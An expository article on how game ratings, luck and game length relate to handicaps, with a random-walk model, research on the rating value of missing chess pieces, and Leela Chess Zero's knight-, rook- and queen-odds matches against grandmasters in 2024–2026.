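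Time controls affect the number of skill levels because hurried players are less consistent. If the favourite wins less often, the same people form fewer levels. The European federation leaves out Go games with less than 30 minutes of thinking time because of this inconsistency. By December 2026 FIDE was counting faster "accelerated" classical games towards its main chess list, and Carlsen lost 19 points in the month of a tournament that included them. Cauwet and colleagues' figure for 9 by 9 Go comes from programs playing with five minutes a side, the weakest of which chose moves at random. The figure would be different with another time limit or a stronger bottom player.

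As a game gains players, its rating list usually gets longer, mostly at the bottom. Garry Kasparov was rated 2800 in 1990, and Carlsen had almost exactly the same rating 36 years later, although the number of rated players had grown enormously. This doesn't show that chess players have failed to improve, because ratings from different decades don't measure playing quality on the same scale. Young games are harder to judge, because few people have had time to explore them. The estimate for League of Legends uses ratings from the end of its second season, when nobody had played it for very long.

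Some levels also take much more work to reach than others. In the forum thread that compared chess and Go, members argued over whether to count the ten ranks from 30 to 20 kyu, since beginners pass through them quickly. Under the current formula, those ranks make up nearly five of Go's 43 levels. The last five levels below the top professionals take a talented child years of full-time study, and most people never reach them.

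### Spread, ceiling and handicap

A rating list is a good record of how far apart existing players are. Twenty levels on FIDE's list mean that the formula puts 19 steps between a 1400 player and Carlsen, with the stronger player expected to score 60% at each step, and games between neighbours on the list test that prediction every day. But a longer list need not mean a deeper game. One contributor to the same thread compared measuring depth this way to judging a mountain's height by how far hikers climb before they give up.

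The 1990 chess rating list ended with Kasparov at 2800, and no one could have told from it that engines would be hundreds of points stronger within 25 years. The list would have been the same if perfect play were only slightly stronger than his.

Rating records also don't show how many rating points a handicap is worth. The European Go system rates handicap games, but it assumes the value of a stone. It reduces the gap between the players by 100 points for each stone, less 50, so if Black takes five stones, a gap of 550 points shrinks to 100. The 100 points come from the grades, which assume that one stone makes up for one rank. In chess, FIDE assumes no value for a handicap and doesn't rate games in which a player starts without a rook, so its list is equally compatible with a rook worth 300 points and a rook worth 1500.

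## A model of when skill overcomes a handicap

Ratings measure how often one player beats another from an even start. A simple model that treats a game as a lead moving up and down can link that advantage to the size of the handicap it overcomes. The model is only an illustration and uses round numbers.

A stronger player starts H pawns behind. On each move, meaning one turn by each side, that player gains d pawns on average, give or take a random amount with standard deviation s. After n moves the player expects to have gained nd pawns and to lead by nd − H. The random amounts partly cancel out, so their total has a standard deviation of s√n, which grows more slowly than n. The chance of ending ahead is then about

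Φ((nd − H) / (s√n))

The fraction is the expected final lead divided by the typical size of the accumulated luck. Φ, the normal distribution function, converts the fraction into a probability, which is the share of a bell curve that lies below that value. The probability is 50% for a fraction of 0, 84% for 1 and 16% for −1.

Suppose the stronger player gives a knight, so that H is 3, and let d be 0.1 and s be 0.5. Over 40 moves the player gains four pawns on average and expects to finish one ahead. Luck over those moves has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √40, or 3.16 pawns, so the expected lead is 0.32 standard deviations and the chance of finishing ahead is 62%. Over 20 moves the player gains only two pawns on average, expects to finish one behind, and has a 33% chance of finishing ahead. The chances are even at H/d, or 30 moves.

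Chess also has draws. If any final lead of less than one pawn counts as a draw, the stronger player wins 50% of 40-move games, draws 24% and loses 26%. The stronger player's score is still 62%, so the simple formula is good enough for what follows.

### Length and luck

Tripling the luck gives the second row of this table.

| Random variation per move | Ahead after 20 moves | Ahead after 40 moves |
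|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 33% | 62% |
| s = 1.5 | 44% | 54% |

Longer games favour the stronger player, because expected gains grow in proportion to n and the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. After 100 moves, the stronger player is ahead 92% of the time with the smaller s and 68% of the time with the larger s.

Luck pulls the odds towards even, so it helps whichever side is expected to lose, which is the stronger player at 20 moves and the weaker player at 40. Basketball analysts use this to advise teams. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) compares ten two-point shots that go in 60% of the time with ten three-point shots that go in 40% of the time. Both average 12 points, but the variance of the total is 9.6 for the twos and 21.6 for the threes. A team that needs at least 15 points from those ten shots has a 17% chance with twos and a 37% chance with threes. If it needs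 only 10, its chance is 83% with twos and 62% with threes.

*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) argues that a team likely to lose should accept a lower expected score to gain more variance. The same holds for a player giving odds. In the 20-move game, a riskier style that halves d to 0.05 but raises s to 1.5 lifts the chance of ending ahead from 33% to 38%. Once the player has caught up, the advice reverses, and the player should reduce variance even if that lowers the expected score.

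### One handicap or a handicap in every game

Small edges also add up over a match. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins a best-of-9 match 62% of the time and a best-of-101 match 84% of the time. The same model applies, with games in place of moves. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so the average gain per game is 0.1 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1.

How length affects a handicap depends on how often the stronger side has to accept it. Suppose the 55% player starts the match three games behind. The formula gives a 24% chance of finishing ahead after nine games and 76% after 101, because the player accepts the handicap only once and has more games to make it up. If the player instead gives odds in every game, and these cut the chance of winning each game to 45%, a longer match lowers the chance of finishing ahead, from 38% over nine games to 16% over 101.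 Longer games help a player who gives rook odds, but a longer match at rook odds helps only if the player is already the favourite in each game.

### The same formula in sport

Statisticians use this model to estimate a team's chance of winning from a given score. Polson and Stern (2015), in *The implied volatility of a sports game*, take the current lead, add the gain the team can expect in the time left, and divide by the standard deviation of that gain, which shrinks with the square root of the remaining time. They apply this to the 2013 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Betting odds made the Baltimore Ravens four-point underdogs against the San Francisco 49ers and implied a standard deviation of 10.6 points for the final margin. At half-time the Ravens led by 15. They could expect to lose two points of that lead in the second half, and the remaining standard deviation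 was 7.5, so their chance of winning was Φ(13/7.5), or 96%.

For the 49ers, this was a handicap game with half the time gone, and the formula gave them a 4% chance of winning. Had they started the whole game 15 points behind, it would have given them 15%. Bettors gave the Ravens about a 90% chance at half-time, lower than the formula's 96%. The 49ers nearly took the lead late in the game, but the Ravens won 34–31.

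Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, checked a random-walk model against about 40,000 games of basketball, American football and ice hockey. For equal basketball teams, they calculate that a 10-point lead with 7.87 minutes left is 90% safe, meaning that the score has a 90% chance of never returning to level. An 18-point lead at half-time is equally safe. A team that draws level is as likely to lose from there as to win, so the trailing team wins about 5% of the time. The model overestimated the safety of a basketball lead by at most 6.2 percentage points. It also fit hockey well but was less accurate for football, where small leads held up better than predicted, possibly because many college teams are badly mismatched.

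The model's version for unequal teams most closely resembles a handicap match, in which the weaker side starts with a lead. The stronger team's lead is almost always safe when the gap in strength is large, while the weaker team's lead is safe only if it is big or little time remains.

Clauset and colleagues also compare skill with luck over a whole game, using a ratio equal to nd²/s² in the notation used here. The ratio is 1.6 for the 40-move chess game when s is 0.5, 0.18 when s is 1.5, and 0.77 for professional basketball. The basketball figure is probably too high, because the calculation attributes all of a typical winning margin to the difference in strength.

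### The weaker side's errors set the limit

A chess player can gain only from the opponent's errors, whereas a basketball team can score against a defence that does nothing wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines errors in chess as departures from perfect play.

In chess-like games, d is the opponent's average error per move minus the player's own, so it can't exceed the opponent's average error. The weaker side's headroom is its distance from perfect play. If that side loses e pawns a move on average, no opponent can give it more than about n × e pawns in a game of n moves and keep an even chance.

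*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) estimates e, the average error per move, by comparing rated players' moves with an engine's preferences. The estimate is 0.088 pawns for players rated 2200 and 0.057 for players rated 2700. A game contains about 30 decisions that matter, so a perfect opponent would recover 2.6 pawns against the 2200 player and 1.7 against the 2700 player. A 2700 player facing a 2200 player would recover only the difference, 0.9 pawns.

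These figures are too low for handicap games because Regan scales errors down when one side is ahead, having found that people give away more when they lead. His later article, *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), reports that players rated 2600 lose about 0.06 pawns a move in even positions and 0.12 when they are 0.75 pawns ahead. His scaling divides each small loss by one plus the lead in pawns. On that scale a three-pawn lead counts as ln 4, or 1.39, and the 1.7 units that a 2700 player gives away in a game equal a starting lead of 4.6 pawns.

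The estimated limit against a 2700 player is therefore 1.7 to 4.6 pawns. Kaufman estimates that starting without a knight is a handicap of about 3 pawns, and starting without a rook about 4, so the range runs from less than a knight to more than a rook. For a 2200 player, the scaled calculation gives 13 pawns, well over a queen. That figure is unreliable because Regan left out positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead. Games with missing pieces are a better guide to the limits.

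The model doesn't include the total length of the skill chain. Adding ten levels of beginners at the bottom of chess would not change the handicap a grandmaster can give a master. Levels above the weaker player matter more, since they reflect that player's headroom, but they don't convert into pawns at a fixed rate. In the model, the stronger player wins 60% of games without a handicap when nd is about a quarter of s√n. Two players are therefore about 4nd/(s√n) levels apart, while the handicap that makes them even is nd. A player who gains three pawns over 40 moves can give a knight however much luck is involved, but is nearly four levels above the opponent when s is 0.5 and only a little more than one when s is 1.5. Reducing luck adds levels without increasing the handicap, as with deca-chess and coin-chess.

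Against a perfect opponent, e is zero and a lost position stays lost. The formula doesn't show this, because it allows s to stay large when d is zero. In chess, the random variation comes from errors too, so a player can't get lucky against an opponent who makes none. In backgammon, a player can still win a lost position through lucky dice, even against perfect play.

Luck matters less in games between engines as their play improves. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, by Berg, reports that draws between equally rated engines rise from 46% to 84% of games as their ratings climb from about 2900 to about 3500. The Stockfish FAQ now defines one pawn as the lead that wins half of all games against an equal opponent. Stockfish's developers refitted the curve that converts leads into winning chances in September 2026, using two million games between near-identical versions,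 according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). With about three quarters of the material still on the board, the new curve gives 98.7% draws from an evaluation of zero. The chance of winning is about 12% with a lead of 0.6 pawns and 88% with a lead of 1.4.

Weaker engines had a much flatter curve. Chess Programming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo* describes a 2007 fit to 405,460 computer games, in which a one-pawn lead scores about 64% and a three-pawn lead 85%. The model gives nearly the same two figures for equal players with s at 0.5 and 34 moves left, so the s in the illustration is plausible for programs of that period. Stockfish's curve in effect accounts for how much of the game is left, because it depends on how much material remains, but the 2007 curve has no such term.

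### Do leads in chess move at random?

Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2012), in *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning*, tested the idea on 73,444 high-level games. They tracked White's lead by having an engine evaluate every position. To show how a skill gap affects the spread of leads, they update the lead as the model here does, adding a constant for the skill gap and random noise at each step.

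Real games fit the model only partly. The lead hardly changes for the first seven to ten moves, because the players are following known openings. After that, in drawn games, doubling the number of moves multiplies the variance of the lead by 2.8. Luck alone would double it, and a spread of fixed skill gaps with no luck would quadruple it, so 2.8 is consistent with a mixture of the two. But large swings are more common than in a bell curve, and successive changes tend to cancel each other. Decisive games look much like draws until the last few moves, when the lead suddenly grows.

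Some of the cancelling may come from the way engines score positions. Krivov (2011), in *Optimal Dimensionality Reduction of Complex Dynamics*, found the same effect in 10,000 decisive games that the program GNU Chess played against itself. He then adjusted the values of the pieces and other features until the evaluation behaved like a true random walk. The adjusted evaluation accurately predicted the winning chances from each position. The walk starts in a fairly flat region, where the lead may change hands many times. Past a certain point on either side, the slope becomes steep and a return is very unlikely.

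### Leads that grow and games that shrink

That slope is the model's biggest omission for handicap games. In chess, extra pieces help capture more pieces, so a lead tends to grow even if the stronger player keeps making better moves. If the deficit grows by 2% a move, with d still at 0.1 and H at 3, the break-even point moves from 30 moves to 46. Above 3.3%, the three-pawn deficit grows by more than 0.1 a move, so the stronger player falls further behind on average as the game goes on. A longer game then helps the weaker side, which reverses the simple model's first lesson.

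Sports differ in how a lead affects later scoring. *Predicting sports scoring dynamics with restoration and anti-persistence* (2015) distinguishes restoration, where leads tend to shrink, from momentum, where the leading team is more likely to score again. Clauset and colleagues find slight restoration in professional basketball, where the losing team scores a little faster in proportion to its deficit.

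The leader in chess can also shorten the game. Krivov notes that a player with a decisive advantage need only trade pieces while keeping it. If trades end the game at move 20 instead of move 40, the stronger player's chance in the first example drops from 62% to 33%. Trades also simplify positions, and Krivov's program played better as its lead grew.

This seems to conflict with Regan's finding that people lose more pawns per move when they are ahead, but both can be true because the effect of an extra pawn depends on the size of the lead. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), a defender can usually hold when one pawn behind, and a two-pawn lead mostly wins, but increasing a lead from ten pawns to eleven makes no difference. A player with a large lead can therefore lose several pawns without endangering the win. Regan's scaling partly allows for this, but he and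 a colleague also found evidence that people's larger errors when ahead are not simply rational carelessness.

### Errors that come in clusters

The formula uses only the average and spread of the gains per move, and assumes that moves are independent. Two opponents with the same average error can be very different to play against. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) uses a random walk of players' errors to update ratings faster than game results alone would. For part of the mathematics, it assumes that errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common, large ones are rare and the standard deviation equals the mean. If an opponent's errors follow this distribution and average 0.1 pawns a move, a perfect player who starts three pawns behind would be ahead 1% of the time after 20 moves and 94% of the time after 40.

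An opponent who plays perfectly except for a 1-in-40 chance on each move of losing four pawns at once still loses 0.1 pawns a move on average. The perfect player needs one such blunder to overcome the handicap, and the chance of at least one is 64% in 40 moves and 40% in 20. The result is therefore uncertain at any length, whereas against the steady opponent it depends on whether the game lasts about 30 moves.

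Time pressure concentrates errors near the end. An opponent might lose 0.05 pawns a move for 30 moves and 0.25 a move for the last ten. This also adds up to four pawns in 40 moves, but by move 30 the player giving odds has recovered only 1.5 of the three pawns. That player's main task is to avoid losing before the opponent runs short of time.

Errors also cluster in difficult positions, and difficulty probably matters more than the clock. Anderson and colleagues collected 24.6 million positions from online games and 880,000 from top tournaments, all with six pieces or fewer, where tables of perfect play identify every error. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time left did. The stronger player can therefore raise the weaker side's average error by steering towards difficult positions.

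## What a missing piece costs at different levels of skill

The random-walk model counts a handicap in pawns, while players measure skill in rating points. For computer games there is a standard conversion between the two. It comes from the 2007 fit on Chess Programming Wiki, whose curve has the same form as the Elo formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−P/4))

The two formulas give the same score when the rating difference D equals 100 × P, where P is the lead in pawns, so a lead of one pawn is worth 100 rating points between otherwise equal engines.

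Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan, who made the fit, recorded a game's result whenever exactly five single moves had passed without a capture, and grouped the results by the pieces left on the board. They counted a knight as 4 pawns, a rook as 6 and a queen as 12, which makes these pieces worth 400, 600 and 1200 points. Muller objects in *Winning percentage and centipawns* that 4 is high for a knight, which makes the pawn's value too low. If a knight is worth 3.25 pawns and still 400 points, a pawn is worth 123. This is close to the result Muller got when he had the engine Fairy-Max play itself with one side a pawn short. The other side scored 68%, which he puts at about 125 points. Adam Hair later checked the conversion on Chess Programming Wiki against games between engines rated above 2700, taken from a collection of over 900,000 engine games, and reported that they supported it.

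### A pawn among masters

In a 1999 *Chess Life* article, Kaufman tried the same thing with people. He searched nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300 for positions where one side had kept a material lead for three full moves. He then compared the leaders' performance ratings with their actual ratings.

The effect of losing a pawn is hard to measure because some players simply lose it, while others give it up for an attack or better-placed pieces. Kaufman assumed that the side behind has, on average, compensation worth half of what it lost, and called this "fair but arbitrary". With this assumption, a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Without it, the figure would be about 100, the same as in the computer games, where the side behind may also have had compensation.

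Kaufman also calculated the 200-point value of a pawn another way. White's first move is worth about 40 rating points in master play and puts White half a move ahead, so a whole move is worth 80. In opening theory a pawn is worth between two and three moves, and 2.5 × 80 is 200. He then multiplied 200 by 3.5, his value for a knight at the start of the game, to get 700 points. He concluded that Garry Kasparov, then rated 2815, would be evenly matched at knight odds with a player rated 2115. He expected material to be worth fewer points among weaker players and more among grandmasters.

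### Stockfish against itself

The largest experiment on this question suggests the opposite for weak players. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, a 2022 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Hintze had the engine Stockfish 11 play both sides. He varied its strength by setting its search depth, the nominal number of single moves it looks ahead, from 1 to 20. At each depth he tried 21 starting sets, from all the pieces down to a set missing the queen, a bishop and a knight. Every pair of the resulting 420 configurations played nine games with each colour, about 1.6 million games in all. Each game began from a random position of Fischer 960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces, so that memorised openings would not matter.

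To turn the results into ratings, Hintze gave every configuration 1200 points and drew ten million random pairings, deciding each by chance with odds based on the pair's 18 games. The ratings ran from below −5000 to 40,000. He then paired only configurations within 400 points of each other, which narrowed the range to roughly −2500 to 5000, and averaged the ratings from 50 such tournaments.

These numbers were not yet tied to ordinary ratings, so Hintze matched full-strength Stockfish at each depth against Stockfish set to play at fixed ratings from 1400 to 2800, and looked for the depth at which each setting broke even. This gave ratings for depths 2 to 12. A straight line through those points extended the ratings to the other depths, putting depth 1 at about 1600 and depth 20 at about 3300, close to the 3400 on an engine rating list. He then fitted a seventh-degree polynomial linking the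 two sets of ratings for the 20 configurations with all their pieces, and used it to convert the other 400.

Hintze found that the number of Elo points a player loses when a piece is removed depends strongly on the player, and that shallow searchers lose more than deep ones. He also remarks that both weak and strong players lose more than average ones, which he attributes partly to the Elo scale stretching differences at its two ends.

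That remark has a simpler explanation, at least in part. The weakest of the 20 configurations used to fit the polynomial is depth 1 with every piece. Any depth-1 player missing a piece is weaker than that, so its converted rating is extrapolated, and high-degree polynomials tend to become very steep outside their data. Hintze's chart of losses for players below about 2500 has a scale reaching 4000 points, though a loss of more than about 1600 would leave his weakest player with a negative rating. At the strong end, the ratings from depth 13 upwards all depend on the straight line. The U-shape therefore depends most on the ratings at the two ends, which he was least able to check.

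Hintze's ranking of the handicaps seems more reliable than his estimates of their size in points. He was surprised that losing a bishop and a pawn was a bigger handicap than losing a rook, because textbook values put the rook higher. But this follows from Kaufman's estimates for the starting position, which put a rook only about half a pawn above a bishop. Hintze calls his results a "well-informed hypothesis".

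### Odds between people

Kaufman's other estimates come from decades of giving odds. In the forum thread *Human odds games* (2019), he estimates the ratings of players who are an even match for him at different odds, in games of about ten minutes a side plus five seconds a move. He would rate a player who needs knight odds at 1800, rook odds at 1600, two knights or queen for knight at 1400, rook and knight at 1200, and queen odds at 1000. In an earlier remark quoted in the forum thread *Chess*, he puts his own rating at about 2400, so a knight is worth about 600 points between him and his students. He also guesses that a knight is worth around 1000 points when the weaker player is near International Master level, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. Another member of the 2019 thread reports beating some children with only pawns,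 because they neither captured the pawns nor stopped them from reaching the last row.

The thread's starter suggested that a handicap's value might grow with the square of the rating, and Kaufman adopted the idea for rapid games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds. For two players whose ratings average 2000, he gave 100 points for a pawn, 200 for pawn and move, 500 for a knight and 700 for a rook. For other averages, he multiplied these values by (average/2000)². The table compares this scale with his other estimates for a knight.

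| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Kaufman's estimate of the gap | Gap on his 2019 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3400 | 2400 | 1000 | 1051 |
| 2815 | 2115 | 700 | 760 |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 | 551 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 | 320 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 | 195 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 | 125 |

The agreement is good at the top and poor at the bottom, where the scale gives less than two thirds of his earlier guess. All the numbers come from one man, and the Kasparov row is a calculation for slow tournament play, so the table shows only whether his estimates are consistent with each other.

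Better evidence comes from a handicap in every chess game. White moves first, and FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) measures that advantage at two levels. It was 19 rating points in 622,658 games between players averaging 1800, and 36 points in 97,297 games between players averaging 2400. The first move was worth 1.89 times as much to the stronger group, and Kaufman's square rule predicts 1.78. Two levels can't show whether a square is the right curve, and the first move is a much smaller advantage than a knight, but the data come from a large number of real games between people. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, sets out to fit a new curve for grandmasters because the site's own curve, built on games by players rated 2300 online, underestimates how often grandmasters win from a given lead in slow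 games.

### Why the engine and human figures disagree

Kaufman's weak players lose few points when a piece is missing, and Hintze's lose many. Part of the reason must be the kind of mistakes each group makes. A person rated 1600 regularly leaves a piece where the opponent can take it. Stockfish rarely does, even at depth 1, because it still follows a series of captures to the end, although it plays badly in other ways. When two such programs play each other, the one with an extra knight seldom loses that advantage through a blunder, so the other has little chance.

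A handicap is also worth more rating points when an engine plays a copy of itself. Kaufman reports in the forum thread *13 years of computer chess* that he noticed this in 2015. The engine Komodo, which he helped to develop, gave a knight to its own previous version and managed only three draws in 404 games, which implies that the knight was worth well over 1000 points. Earlier tests against unrelated engines had put it at about 700. Kai Laskos found the same effect for two missing pawns, which were worth about 450 points against a slowed-down copy of Komodo and about 350 against a different engine. Kaufman thinks this happens because two copies agree about which positions are bad for the side giving odds, so the side with the extra piece avoids trouble, whereas engines with different judgement blunder into wild positions where the stronger one can win.

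Five years later, Kaufman (2020), in *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, had Komodo 14 play itself from 1000 positions with a knight missing. The side without the knight won one game, drew one and lost 998. He converted this into 1139 Elo points, and another member objected that the Elo scale can't handle scores so close to zero. The objection is fair, because the formula would give 1200 if the one draw had been a loss, and Elo's original bell curve gives only about 840 for the actual score. In the same month, Stockfish 11, listed at 3537, broke even without a knight against unrelated engines rated about 2750, which puts the knight's value at nearly 800 points.

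One match suggests that games between unrelated engines are no better a guide to people than games between copies of Stockfish. Kaufman, in *Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess to a master*, reports that Komodo gave a knight to Fritz 11, rated 2853 on an engine list, and won by 13 to 7. Komodo had just lost all three games at the same odds to a man of nearly 75 with a FIDE rating of 2114. The time limit against the man was three times as long, but that can hardly make up for a rating 700 points lower. Blass had earlier argued that older programs play far below their usual level when they are well ahead, because they keep looking for the best move instead of the safest one. A player rated 2100 wrote in the Fritz thread that he beats any engine fairly consistently with an extra knight, by choosing simple openings and trading pieces.

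In Hintze's ratings, each configuration met only others within 400 points, and 400 of the 420 were missing pieces. The rating loss for a missing knight is therefore the sum of many small differences, mostly between handicapped players. Kaufman's figures instead describe a single large difference between a player with all the pieces and a much stronger one who gives odds. The two may not agree, since the Elo formula is least reliable over large gaps.

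Hintze suggests that deep searchers lose less partly because they draw more often and against a wider range of opponents, and draws keep the two sides' ratings close together. This can't be the full explanation for people, because in FIDE's figures draws rose from 22% of games at a rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400, and White's advantage still grew.

Thinking time matters too. When the Stockfish testers quadrupled it in a set of games at knight odds, Stockfish's score against three engines fell from 44.9% to 40.3%, though some of that drop may be chance, since there were only 600 games at each setting. The difference is probably larger among people. In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman proposes games of 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in which Komodo, counted as 3400, would give a knight to a player rated 2000. That makes the knight worth 1400 points, compared with 911 for the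 same pair on his rapid scale. Hintze's engines played without a clock and searched to a fixed depth.

### Using a figure at another level

The *Chess* thread also relays estimates for grandmasters, based on short matches against a leading program. These can be compared with Kaufman's scale for players averaging 2000.

| Handicap | Average rating 2000 | Grandmaster level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
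| Pawn and move | 200 | 450 | 2.3 |
| Pawn and two moves | 300 | 600 | 2.0 |
| Knight | 500 | 1100 | 2.2 |
| Rook | 700 | 1400 | 2.0 |

The points roughly double, but the proportions barely change. As Muller (2016) explains, stronger players win more often with any extra material, whether a pawn or something else, so the effect of strength cancels when one value is divided by another. He adds that this holds only while scores stay between about 25% and 75%. The two columns may not be independent, since Kaufman had engine matches against grandmasters in mind when he made his scale.

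Large handicaps between strong players fall outside Muller's range. *PAWN* (2026) values pieces by taking them off the board and measuring how far Stockfish's evaluation moves. It gets 3.29 pawns for a knight and only 5.14 for a queen. The gap is small because recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions by the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A side missing a knight has already mostly lost, so losing more material changes those chances little.

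A rating value for a handicap applies only at the skill level where it was measured. Suppose a club player rated 1600 read that a knight is worth 1100 points and offered one to a player rated 500. On Kaufman's 2024 table for rapid games, a fair opponent for the club player would be rated about 1340. An old estimate can also be too low for strong players. The Chess Variant Pages' *Pawn and Move* cites a nineteenth-century source that gave the receiver of pawn and move two wins for every loss, or about 125 points. On Kaufman's scale, that fits players averaging about 1600, but it is less than a third of the later estimate for grandmasters.

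A knight's value in skill levels also depends on how strong the players are. By Kaufman's estimates, at 70.4 rating points per level, a knight is worth about three levels between players rated 1100 and 900, eight or nine between Kaufman and his students, and 14 when the weaker player is an International Master. A six-level advantage is therefore more than enough to overcome the loss of a knight near the bottom of that range and far too small near the top. Kaufman notes that against a strong enough opponent, no rating may be high enough to make up for the missing knight.

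## Matches in which engines give pieces to strong human players

Matches against strong human players are better evidence than games between engines of the handicap an engine can give a person. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played odds matches against the engine Rybka in 2007/2008 and against Komodo in 2017, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Grandmasters kept winning at knight odds. David Smerdon of Australia, for example, beat Komodo 5–1 in 2020. A later version, Komodo Dragon, did better over three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, winning three games, drawing eight and losing ten. In *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Marcogio9 (2024) calls this the best result so far at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, a speed at which no grandmaster had ever lost an official match at knight odds.

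Since 2024, Leela Chess Zero has done much better than Komodo, especially in fast games. The table lists Leela's main results. A time control of 15+10 means 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

| Date | Opponent and FIDE rating | Leela's handicap | Time control | Leela's score | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara, 2688 | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3 of 10 | −147 |
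| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | Knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 | +280 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang, close to Navara's | Knight | 10+5, later 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 | +130 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, 2473 | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5 of 8 | −44 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, second in the world | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5 of 9 | +492 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 | +338 |
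| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 | +130 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, average 2166 | Rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 | +155 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 | −62 |

The last column uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a rating difference. For example, Leela without a knight scored as well against Lenderman as a player rated 280 points above him would be expected to score with all the pieces. In a ten-game match, chance can easily move this figure by 100 points either way.

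### Knight odds, 2024 to January 2025

By the end of February 2024, the Leela project was running several odds bots, which anyone can challenge, on the playing site Lichess. According to Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, the knight-odds bot, which starts without its queenside knight, scored 92% over 1,123 games in a month against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2389. Navara, a Czech grandmaster, then beat it 7–3 on 30 March, although it was running on four powerful graphics cards.

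Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. He set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. During the match he chose to shorten the time control to give Leela a better chance. He won both games at 5+3, scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2, and scored half a point from two games at 3+1. He was short of time in both losses. In the first, he was still winning when Leela broke through in the centre. He lost the second on the clock, though by then Leela also had the better position.

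The project next trained a neural network specifically for games with missing pieces. In an unofficial match on Lichess, the network beat Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. This was a much better result than in the match against Navara, but the new network may not be the only reason, because the opponents were different and Marcogio9 doesn't report how Lenderman prepared.

Liang's match began on 12 December 2024 at a time control of 10+5, with Leela playing without its queenside knight and its kingside knight in alternate games. The first player to win six games would take the match, and Liang could ask for a different time control after every two games, according to the announcement in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Leela won six games, drew seven and lost one. All six wins came in the ten games at 3+2, and the other four were draws. Liang won the slower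 games 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. Other leading grandmasters then played the bot, mostly at 3+2, with similar results.

Benjamin's match, from 25 to 27 January 2025, was the project's first knight-odds exhibition at classical speed. Benjamin was 60 and had once been rated 2620. He was IBM's grandmaster consultant when its computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly because the project limited it to 20,000 positions per move.

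Benjamin won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a type of position that has long troubled engines, according to VnExpress. He drew the next two, the fourth by choosing to repeat moves despite a winning advantage. In the fifth he missed a tactic, lost a piece, and lost the game. After that he played safely to protect his lead, drawing the sixth and seventh games by repetition although he was ahead in material. Leela drew the last game from a losing endgame, and Benjamin won the match 4.5–3.5.

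The score probably makes the match look closer than it was, since Benjamin gave up winning chances for draws that helped him win the match. Leela scored half a point in the first three games. The project then raised its limit to 30,000 positions a move, and it scored 3 out of 5 in the remaining games. In a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman says this could be a coincidence, but he also reports about 500 games without a loss after the change, apart from one forfeit caused by a Windows update. The extra positions alone can't explain such a run. Regan estimates that engines gain 30 rating points per doubling of speed, so a 50% increase is worth less than 20 points.

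Which knight Leela gave up also mattered. Kaufman notes that Leela scored evenly without its kingside knight, so it lost the match in the games without its queenside knight. That difference is based on four games of each kind.

### Blitz against the best players in the world

A day after Benjamin's match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then second on the FIDE list, played nine blitz games against the same bot at knight odds, losing eight and drawing one. The international master Mario Villanueva, rated 2454, lost 169 and won two of his last 177 games against the bot up to late January, mostly at 3+2. From that record, Kaufman calculated that it performed at about 3050 on FIDE's blitz scale, well above Magnus Carlsen's blitz rating.

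By May 2025, players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games at these odds, without a single win. Nakamura then did better, as Kaufman (2025) describes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Nakamura meant to play three games, but after winning the first and losing the next two, he decided to go on until he won again. After 16 games he had one win, two draws and 13 losses, ten of them in a row. He was talking to an online audience throughout, but Kaufman doubts this hurt him much, because Nakamura regularly wins a weekly online tournament for titled players while doing the same.

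In June, Nakamura took an extra rook instead of a knight and lost again, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. According to Kaufman, he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The two matches suggest that, at that speed, starting without a rook lowers Leela's performance by about 200 rating points more than starting without a knight. Nakamura had the first move in most of the rook games, which raised that estimate, but Leela ran on a faster graphics card than in the knight match, which lowered it. Nakamura also drew a match at bullet speed in which Leela started without its queen.

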